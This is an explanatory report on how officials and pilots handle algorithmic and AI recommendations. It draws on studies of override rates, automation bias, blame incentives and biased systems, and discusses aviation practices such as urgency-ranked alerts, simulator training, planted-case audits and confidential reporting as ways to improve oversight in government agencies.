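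An override rate also depends on how common each recommendation is, because people tend to reject the rarer one more often even if they don't distrust it. The bail judges rejected 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, but this doesn't necessarily mean they particularly distrusted detention. They detained only about 17% of defendants, so if they had ignored the algorithm completely, they would have rejected about 83% of recommendations to detain and 17% of those to release. The Swedish figures, 54% for programmes and 9% for independent search, follow the same pattern.

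### Mistakes that people have seen

People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of air passengers. Participants chose whether a cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed, some saw how the human had, and others saw both or neither.

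The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for students and 90–97% more for states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, this was true even of those who saw the model outperform the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to choose the human.

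Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested people who had not seen any errors and found that they preferred algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured its influence as

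weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Participants gave advice an average weight of 45% when it came from the "algorithm" and 30% when it came from the "people". In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms may therefore be people's confidence in their own judgement. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, which made their forecasts less accurate.

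Hospital doctors have far more opportunity than pilots to lose confidence in this way. They may see several irrelevant alerts a day, whereas most pilots in the EUROCONTROL survey had received no resolution advisories in five years. Few pilots gave distrust as their reason for departing from an advisory. But the doctors' behaviour can be explained without aversion, since experts judged most of the overrides they reviewed to be sound. Doctors can also reject one alert and accept the next, whereas participants in three of the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues had to choose the model or the human for ten forecasts at once.

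### Knowledge that the system lacks

Extra information does not always improve decisions. Staff in Allegheny County could look up records and hear the allegation, and they caught many scores that were too low. Bail judges also saw facts that the algorithm did not use, but the weaker judges reacted to poor clues, such as a missing telephone number.

A recommendation can also keep people from thinking of something they know. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 professional pilots to divert simulated flights using a tablet. Eight pilots were assigned to each of the software's four versions. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for other diverted flights filling it up.

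Six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had the same basic information but no AI support. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02 on a one-sided test), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table on the screen, so a general warning about its limits was not enough to prevent the oversight. The two pilots in the recommendation group who did consider the traffic had set the recommendations aside and come up with their own options.

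Whether a person improves on a system also depends on how good each is alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

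Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) now update their analysis automatically in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read new studies. This version covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). If performance follows a bell curve, the average result for people with AI would fall at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results alone.

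Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, so the negative figure is based on far fewer results. The comparison also slightly favours the benchmark, because the better performer in a small experiment may be ahead partly by luck. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies, one mostly of older AI and the other of generative AI, show the same pattern.

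Most bail judges and Swedish caseworkers fit this pattern. The Colorado child-protection teams, who also had the caller's allegation, may be an exception.

### Time and workload

Time pressure affects which options people consider. In the airport-closure scenario, where nothing was urgent, 31 of the 32 pilots came up with options of their own. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, many pilots looked only at the first airport in the table. In the versions without recommendations, the software sorted that table by flying time, so the order of a list can influence a hurried person much as a recommendation does. This did no obvious harm here, since all but one of the pilots chose Casablanca, the nearest airport, whether or not they had AI support.

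In Spain, police officers who felt overworked were less likely to raise a woman's risk level. The Colorado score may instead have given teams more time to consider the new allegation. Nevada's drafting tool also saves time, but the expected savings depend on keeping the referee's review short. A faster system improves human judgement only if the agency lets staff spend some of the saved time on the case.

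### Blame and the recommended default

An official may follow a recommendation because rejecting it is personally risky. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe this mathematically. Take a judge who must release or detain a defendant. Let C_D be the harm of detaining someone needlessly, C_R the harm of releasing someone who then commits misconduct, and B the extra blame for such a release if the algorithm had recommended detention. By the earlier cost rule, the judge should release anyone whose probability of misconduct is at most C_D / (C_D + C_R). Blame lowers that cut-off to

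C_D / (C_D + C_R + B)

Suppose C_D is 1 and C_R is 4, so the first cut-off is 20%. If B is 5, the second is 10%. The judge will detain people whose risk is between 10% and 20%, even after considering the algorithm's information and concluding that release would do less harm.

People face this kind of blame only when an override turns out badly, but writing an explanation takes the same effort every time. In the earlier example of the immigration tool, following a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one each did 10 units of harm. If every rejection also takes 10 units of effort, the official never rejects a recommendation. If a rejection instead brings 10 units of blame only when it was wrong, the official still rejects recommendations that are more than 67% likely to be wrong.

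This difference may help explain two of the extremes in the table. Polish clerks reportedly feared trouble with supervisors if they changed a profile, and they almost never changed one. Pilots who ignore a resolution advisory break a strict rule, but the flight will almost certainly end safely, so blame that depends on a collision is a weak deterrent. In Kentucky, fear of blame seems to have encouraged judges to override, because the recommendation was to release.

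McLaughlin and Spiess derive two remedies for cases where judges are too reluctant to reject a recommendation to detain. The algorithm should recommend detention less often. It could also return "don't know" in uncertain cases, which indicates that the risk is intermediate without giving the judge a recommendation to reject. These results come from a model and depend on the designer knowing how the judge will react.

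### Advice that fits existing beliefs

Child-protection teams in Douglas County welcomed scores that matched their own view and explained away the others. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people follow advice more readily when it confirms a stereotype, a more harmful version of this behavior that they call selective adherence.

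Three experiments in the Netherlands tested how people use algorithmic advice. The first two involved 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. Participants acted as school board members and chose which of three teachers would lose their job. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others were told that consultants had.

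| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| First public sample | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Second public sample | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The difference was statistically significant only among civil servants, who were less likely to follow the algorithm. These results do not support a general tendency to defer to machines. But participants saw the contradictory evaluation next to the score and had no backlog, while a benefits officer may have to open a file to find such evidence. The task also had no correct answer, so the experiments cannot show whether participants were right to reject a score that the researchers had described as 95% accurate.

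Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested selective adherence by giving the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. In the second public sample, participants of Dutch descent followed the low score for 12.3% of teachers with the Moroccan name and 8.6% of those with the Dutch name. The evidence is modest, with p-values of 0.042 on the planned one-sided test and 0.083 on a two-sided test. The effect was no stronger for the algorithm than for the consultants.

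The gap reversed among civil servants, to 5.0% for the Moroccan name and 8.3% for the Dutch one. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The authority's risk-selection algorithm had used nationality as a factor. A third of the civil servants named this scandal when asked for an example of a government algorithm, so their answers may reflect unusual alertness to discrimination.

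### Professionals overseeing a biased system

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would filter out a system's bias. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game about repaying a loan. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose from 12 pairs of these people whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

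About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead to discrimination. The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

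Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women. The generic AI led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians. The AI only weakly influenced any single choice, but frequent overrides did not remove the bias. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

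Always following the AI would have earned most participants more than their own choices did. That advantage may be inflated because the researchers trained the models on the same group of applicants and had no separate test set. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

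### Scores, explanations and reasons

Kentucky offers the clearest comparison between a score and a recommendation, because judges there already knew each defendant's risk level when the state added a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that even without a recommendation, a doctor may read a high risk score as advice to order a test. They suggest withholding some borderline scores, which carry little information but can still distort the decision. DWP goes further and hides every fraud score from its officials.

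Asking people to decide before they see the advice protects them from bad advice but can also lead them to give good advice too little weight. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, but users disliked it and had no support while forming their first view. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30–35% of the way from their first estimate towards another person's advice, when moving halfway would usually be more accurate.

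The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in studies where the AI gave explanations, but those studies may have differed in other ways. Research cited by Zhang and colleagues shows that explanations can encourage blind trust, even among experts. In their own study, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system had taken into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Child-protection workers who wrongly assumed that a score included criminal records needed the same kind of information.

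The cases provide only indirect evidence about requiring people to give reasons. Hospital doctors often gave meaningless reasons, while Swedish caseworkers gave useful ones. Suppose an official rejects 100 of 1,000 recommendations and each explanation takes two minutes. Explaining only the rejections takes a little over three hours, but it makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it. Explaining every decision removes that difference but takes about 33 hours. An agency could instead require reasons in a random tenth of cases, chosen after the official has decided. That would take the same time as explaining only the rejections and favour neither choice, but it would leave most rejections unexplained.

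### Deciding in groups

With or without the score, the Colorado teams talked until everyone agreed, so the trial does not show whether groups use advice better than individuals. A group helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three follow the same recommendation, the vote is no better than the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Fügener and colleagues that found that relying too heavily on AI can reduce the diversity of opinions and make group decisions worse.

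One captain in the pilot study said they preserve that diversity by keeping quiet about their preferred airport until the first officer has suggested one. The captain thought an AI could hold back its recommendation in the same way.

### A limited number of overrides

Letting people change some of a system's answers can make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast 20 students' test results. When people could not alter a statistical model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 73% when they could replace up to 10 of the 20. In a second study, with 1,040 people and a different task, the share rose from 47% to 77%.

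The effect on accuracy was less consistent. Forecasts improved in the first study, but in the second, people who could replace 10 forecasts did no better than those who could not change any. Limiting the size of each change worked better. People were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust each forecast by only 2 percentiles as when they could adjust it by 10. Such a limit would suit decisions about amounts, but not yes-or-no decisions such as whether to refuse a benefit. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes another experiment with the same trade-off, in which human involvement increased the use of automated decisions but lowered their accuracy.

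In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out that someone with a fixed number of overrides should use one only if the benefit in the current case is at least as great as the expected value of saving it for later. Rare, very large benefits are therefore a reason to wait. Suppose an official has one override for two cases, and overriding has a 50% chance of helping in each. If the benefit, when there is one, is equally likely to be 2 or 10, saving the override for the second case is worth 3 on average, so the official should not use it for a benefit of 2 in the first. If every benefit is 6, saving the override is still worth 3 on average, but the official should use it in the first case if it would help there.

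The researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelters or scarcer transitional housing. Overrides towards a service were more common when places in it opened up. They also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, which could reflect staffing and intake schedules. The researchers had to reconstruct the standard rule from past decisions, so some apparent overrides may not have been deliberate departures from any recommendation. The study also did not test a formal quota, which could be unfair to a claimant whose case came up after the official had run out of overrides.

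### Support before there is a recommendation

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the software that helped pilots while they were still thinking. In normal flight, it continuously highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway or strong crosswind. In an emergency, it adjusted the highlights but did not recommend an airport. Another version gave the same continuous support and added recommendations once an emergency began.

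| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI support | 1 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |

Neither version with continuous support differed significantly from having no AI, but the groups were too small to rule out a substantial effect. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many of them had already picked out Casablanca during normal flight, so they could use the recommendation to confirm a plan instead of checking an unfamiliar answer.

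The highlights also introduced a bias. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots who saw no highlights dismissed the wet runways as unimportant or did not mention them. Many pilots who saw the red markings found them hard to ignore, even though they too considered the runways safe.

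## Which aviation practices carry over to government decisions

People in aviation have had decades to work out how to handle automated advice, so government agencies have good reason to borrow their practices. Whether a practice will work in an agency depends mostly on five differences between the two settings.

| | Airline cockpit | Government office | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often seconds | Often days | Officials can check the evidence before acting |
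| Outcome | Usually known within minutes | Late, partial or never seen | Agencies learn little from ordinary cases |
| Who is in danger | The crew as well as the passengers | The claimant, child or defendant | Officials have less personal reason to report a fault |
| The question | Will two aircraft come too close? | What is this person entitled to, or likely to do? | People may dispute the right answer |
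| Legal duty | Follow the instruction | Consider each case individually | A blanket rule to obey may be unlawful |

The difference in time between cockpit and government decisions is smaller than it looks. According to Nesta's *Human vs Machine*, social workers who take the first calls about children in several London boroughs have to process 10 to 15 cases a day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that leaves 30 to 45 minutes per case.

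### Ranking alerts by urgency

Cockpit alert systems separate warnings, cautions and advisories by how soon the crew must act, and a benefits agency could sort its alerts in a similar way. An alert should interrupt an official's work if a family's payment will stop tomorrow unless someone checks a document, but a possible mistake in last year's income can wait for the next review. A risk score doesn't measure this urgency, because a claim that is probably wrong can sometimes wait a month, while one less likely to be wrong may need a decision today.

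The best evidence from outside aviation is the comparison of two hospitals, where clinicians accepted more alerts at the hospital whose software ranked alerts by severity. The comparison did not measure whether they were right to accept them.

Even in aviation, ranking alerts can fail when many things go wrong together. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) uses Qantas flight 32 as its main example. An engine on this Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore in 2010, and debris damaged many other systems. For more than 90 minutes the crew worked through a huge number of alerts. The alert software could not adapt its instructions to the overall situation, and it often directed the crew to repeat actions they had already taken. They eventually set the alerts aside, worked out what was still functioning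 and landed safely.

An official who uses separate systems for fraud, debt and housing could face a smaller version of this problem, because each system ranks only its own alerts. Agencies also have to decide whose urgency takes priority. A fraud flag is urgent for the department because money is harder to recover once paid, but the payment is just as urgent for a claimant who has no money for food. Ranking alerts therefore carries over most easily where the law already sets a deadline.

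### A fixed rule on whose instruction prevails

Since the Überlingen collision, pilots have had to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller contradicts it. The rule works partly because two crews have to make coordinated manoeuvres, so each crew's safety depends on what the other does. That reason doesn't apply to risk scores, because one official can reject a score without making it dangerous for another official to follow one.

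An unnecessary detention or refusal of benefits can also do great harm, whereas an unnecessary climb does little. TCAS calculates a manoeuvre from the other aircraft's current distance and reported altitude. A risk score estimates a probability from old records, and someone then has to choose what to do at each level of risk. In the Colorado child-protection trial, slightly fewer than half of the children with the highest possible score could expect to be removed from home within two years. Always following the score would therefore be a poor way to decide which children to remove, and using it to decide which cases to investigate would still ignore the new allegation.

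A narrower rule of precedence could work. For instance, the Department for Work and Pensions could pay a flagged request for a Universal Credit advance if no official has reviewed it within a set number of days. The department, rather than the claimant, would then bear the consequences of a delay, without having to decide whether the claimant is honest. None of the agencies in the earlier cases has published a test of such a rule.

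The US military shows how much difference a general preference for the machine or the person can make. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot missile-defence system with the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both have a mode in which they fire unless a person stops them.

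The Army made automatic mode the default for its Patriot missile system, and critics said its training relied on rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of these incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required an operator's approval to fire, and the operator gave it.

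The Navy preferred human judgement. Several sailors take part in identifying each radar contact, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

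The Patriot operators accepted wrong information, whereas the Vincennes crew disregarded correct information. A handful of incidents 15 years apart cannot establish which policy is safer, especially because the Vincennes crew were under extreme stress. The Patriot incidents are probably the more relevant warning for government agencies, because they happened even with human approval in place, and many agencies rely on that safeguard.

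### Training on simulated failures

Airline pilots practise in simulators for failures they may never meet on a real flight. Call screeners in Allegheny County could practise on old child-protection referrals in which a trainer had altered the score, then learn which errors they missed. The county's own data fault would provide realistic examples.

There is good evidence that staff need help of this kind. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people claim food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Ninety-four of the caseworkers also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, some of them deliberately wrong.

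Caseworkers answered 75% of easy questions correctly without a suggestion, but only 30% with a wrong one. This comparison covers only four questions, but wrong suggestions also reduced accuracy on the harder ones. The caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and more experienced caseworkers did only slightly better. These caseworkers cover many programmes, so government officials who specialise in food benefits might catch more errors.

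The experiment included no training, so it can't show whether practice would have helped, though there is some reason to doubt that it would. Human-factors researchers use the term "control problem" for people's tendency to stop checking a system that is nearly always right. This tendency affects experts as well as novices, and training seems to do little to prevent it. Some of these researchers would rather give the person a separate part of the task than leave them to watch the machine. In a benefits office, for example, the software could check the arithmetic while the official interviews the claimant.

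Trainers also have to know how a system can fail. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a study by researchers in Oxford and Bristol, reports that Boeing kept pilots unaware of MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes. Airlines that did not know about the software could hardly train crews for its failure. The study also covers an English council that used software to predict which older people were likely to fall. Only the supplier could see how part of it worked, so the council would find it hard to design realistic practice cases.

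### Recording every response

European researchers could measure pilots' compliance because radar stations recorded both the advisory and the aircraft's movements. A government agency can measure its officials' compliance more easily, since the recommendation and the decision both pass through its own computers. For the Home Office's immigration tool, a useful record would include the recommendation, the information the official could see, the decision, the reason for it and the time taken.

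Measuring compliance case by case carries over to risk scores because, unlike a duty to comply, it does not assume that officials ought to follow the recommendation. The records can show, for example, that officials accept more recommendations late in the day or when they have a backlog.

An agency cannot tell from the record which overrides were right. Reviewers can re-examine a sample of real cases, but in bail or child protection they cannot know what would have happened under the rejected option. For tasks with clear rules, such as benefit eligibility, the agency can check overrides by adding cases whose correct answers it already knows.

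### A worked audit with planted cases

Airport security already does this on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether it was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

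Suppose 50 officials each decide 2,000 benefit claims a year, using a system that recommends payment or refusal. The agency adds 100 planted claims to each official's caseload. These are old claims with the personal details changed, and two experts have agreed on the right answer to each, as they did for the questions in the Los Angeles experiment. The recommendation is wrong for half of them. The computer stops any planted claim before a payment or letter goes out.

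After a year, the agency has these invented results.

| Recommendation on the planted claim | Number | Officials overrode | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,500 | 1,500 | 60% |
| Right | 2,500 | 250 | 10% |

An audit with only wrong recommendations doesn't measure how often officials override right ones, so it can miss overrides that add more errors than they remove. Suppose officials catch 60% of wrong recommendations but also override 10% of right ones, and a full review of a random sample of real claims shows that the system is wrong 8% of the time. Among the year's 100,000 real claims, officials would correct 4,800 of 8,000 wrong recommendations and wrongly override 9,200 of 92,000 right ones. That leaves 12,400 wrong decisions, compared with 8,000 if they had never overridden anything. The overrides would be worthwhile only if an uncaught wrong recommendation did about twice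 as much harm as a mistaken override.

The results are much less precise for individual officials. Buser and colleagues measured a score's reliability, meaning the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences and not chance. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the threats were hard enough. If r is the reliability of a test and another test has k times as many cases, then

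new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the airport figure held for benefit claims, 50 planted errors would give a reliability of about 0.54, so nearly half the variation between officials would be due to chance. Reaching 0.9, which Buser and colleagues describe as ideal when results have consequences for the individual, would take about 390 planted errors, or nearly eight years at this rate. The agency should therefore use the audit to judge its review system, not to discipline individual officials.

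Planted cases seem to measure a real skill. Screeners who found more planted threats were also better at finding real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But they found a larger share of the planted threats than of the real ones, perhaps because some planted images look artificial. An agency should expect its audit to overstate its officials' performance in the same way, and could check by sending in test claimants from outside. It should also keep replacing the planted claims, since the screeners' scores rose over the four years and familiarity with the images may be part of the reason.

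Planting errors can also make officials more alert, which is one purpose of the airport technique. If the system is wrong in only 1% of real claims, each official receives 20 genuinely wrong recommendations a year, and planting 50 more raises the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to 3.3%. The measured catch rate then applies only while the agency keeps planting errors.

### Confidential reporting without blame

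Since 1976, US pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, NASA runs the scheme because the Federal Aviation Administration recognised that people would not trust one run by the body that enforces the rules. The scheme's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. The volume shows that people are willing to use the scheme, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

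In government, an immigration official could tell an outside body that a recommendation had relied on another person's photograph or immigration status. If officials could report only to their own department, those who feared blame for having accepted earlier recommendations would be less inclined to report. The British Post Office case is an extreme example of what people may fear. Kahn and colleagues describe how the Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its branches.

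Australia has taken a step in this direction. Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies to most federal departments and agencies. They must have a way to manage AI incidents, which *Appendix A* defines to cover the use of a system as well as its malfunction. The policy also requires staff training and safety reporting, according to the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants. But an agency that collects reports about its own tools is in much the same position as the FAA would have been.

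Reporting also depends on someone noticing that something went wrong. A pilot who has a near miss usually knows it, and has a personal interest in preventing another. An official who wrongly refuses a benefit may never hear from the claimant again. A government scheme would therefore need reports from claimants and their advisers too. It would have to get the claimant's case corrected while protecting the identity of any official who reported the mistake.

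### Testing people and the system together

Before regulators approve an aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that it is safe with a crew on board. The 737 MAX passed, although Boeing had assumed that pilots would be the safeguard if MCAS failed. Kahn and colleagues cite US investigators, who found that pilots in the two crashes and an earlier near-crash did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The Oxford and Bristol researchers add that the FAA had increasingly delegated certification work to Boeing, so the company was partly checking its own work.

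Colorado's unemployment agency has tested adjudicators and an AI tool together, as described in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. Agency reviewers then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing which had involved AI.

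All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only 4 seconds per questionnaire, which was not distinguishable from chance. The reviewers also found no significant improvement in quality.

The tool would have looked much better if the trial had compared its drafts only with the questionnaires the agency had originally sent. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the originals in 54% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred what the adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or they may have written better questions because they had no backlog and knew they were in a study. For the same reasons, Magesh and colleagues think the tool might still help in ordinary work, especially when an agency has many inexperienced staff. The trial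 was small, the agency did not choose the adjudicators at random, and nobody measured whether the final decisions on benefits improved.

Testing a tool alone can also overestimate what people will achieve with it. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who saw suggestions that were 96–100% accurate answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with 49% for those who saw none. Gosciak and colleagues attribute the gap between the suggestions' accuracy and the caseworkers' to a lack of trust, since caseworkers often rejected correct suggestions.

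Even a good joint test can go out of date. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers in a 14-week Los Angeles pilot of the real chatbot tended to use it less over time.

Tests also have to include the people a system does not flag. At the English council with the falls tool, staff checked the high-risk list and removed anyone who had died, lived in a care home or was under 65. Nobody checked the people below the threshold, and neither the council's risk assessment nor the supplier's identified this as a problem. No regulator had to certify the tool before the council used it. If the council visited a random sample of people with low scores, it could estimate how many at-risk people the tool missed.
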